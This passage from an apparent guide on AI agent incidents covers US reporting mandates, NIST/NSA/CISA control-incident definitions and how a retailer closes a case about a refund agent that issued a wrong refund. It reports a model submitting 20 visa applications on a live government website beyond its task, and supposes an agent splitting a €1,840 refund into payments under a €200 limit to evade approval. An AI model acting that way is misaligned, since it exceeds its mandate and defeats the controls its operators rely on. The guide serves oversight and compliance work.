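The US administration demanded immediate reports from AI companies in October but named no penalty for failing to send them. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the model had been told to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load.

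On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules. It assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems.

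NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices the next day. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. One example is unauthorised financial transactions. They don't count a prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident, because an attacker directed the agent's actions.

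The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. The invented refund would probably not qualify as a control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent departed from its mandate, and the retailer's agent followed the rule it received and asked for approval. If it had split the €1,840 into ten payments to stay under the €200 limit, the refund probably would qualify.

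By mid-November the task force had moved towards incentives. It advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to an unnamed official in a Bloomberg report cited by Shorouk News. Hoefer explains that companies might otherwise hesitate because a candid report that helps prevent the next incident may also help someone sue or prosecute the company.

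Some US states have binding rules, mainly for large AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). The threshold for reporting is high. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials did not consider the attack on Hugging Face reportable, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities. A US retailer with a faulty refund agent is more likely to have duties under ordinary consumer, privacy and contract law.

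Ordinary deployers may get more guidance from NIST. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and may add a part on AI malfunctions and unintended actions that cause harm. The wrong refund would fit much better in that part than among control incidents.

### Closing the case

The owners of the repairs should confirm that they have made them, but should not close the case. The returns manager signs the test verdicts, then the compliance officer checks the file and signs the closure. A senior manager decides whether to accept the remaining risk, because a bound of 6.5% may be tolerable for €50 refunds but too high for €1,840 ones.

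The US guidance for AI developers is similar. Before an agent resumes work, someone should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The retailer should test how it switches off the refund tool before it lets the agent handle refunds again.

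The file for the invented refund should hold:

- the original trace, the timeline and the saved copy of the index;
- each cause, with the replays or other evidence for it, and any disagreement that remains;
- the list of 46 refunds, the decision to let them stand and the name of the person who made it;
- the results of the search for customers harmed by other outdated policies, with proof of any payments to them;
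- the date, owner and software version of each repair;
- the test results before and after the repairs, including proper refunds and the trial with approvers;
- the figures from the weeks after release;
- each reporting duty considered, when the retailer became aware of the facts, and why it did or did not report.

A decision not to report an incident needs as much explanation as a report, since a regulator may ask about it years later. "The agent sent no customer's data to anyone else; we checked all 46 traces" is better than "Not a data breach" because it gives the regulator something to verify.

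The compliance officer should refuse to sign if a repair is only planned. If the catalogue correction must wait for a new system in spring, the case can stay open with a temporary check on laptops, an owner and a date. The officer should also reopen a closed case if the same cause produces another wrong refund, so the new investigator starts with the old evidence.
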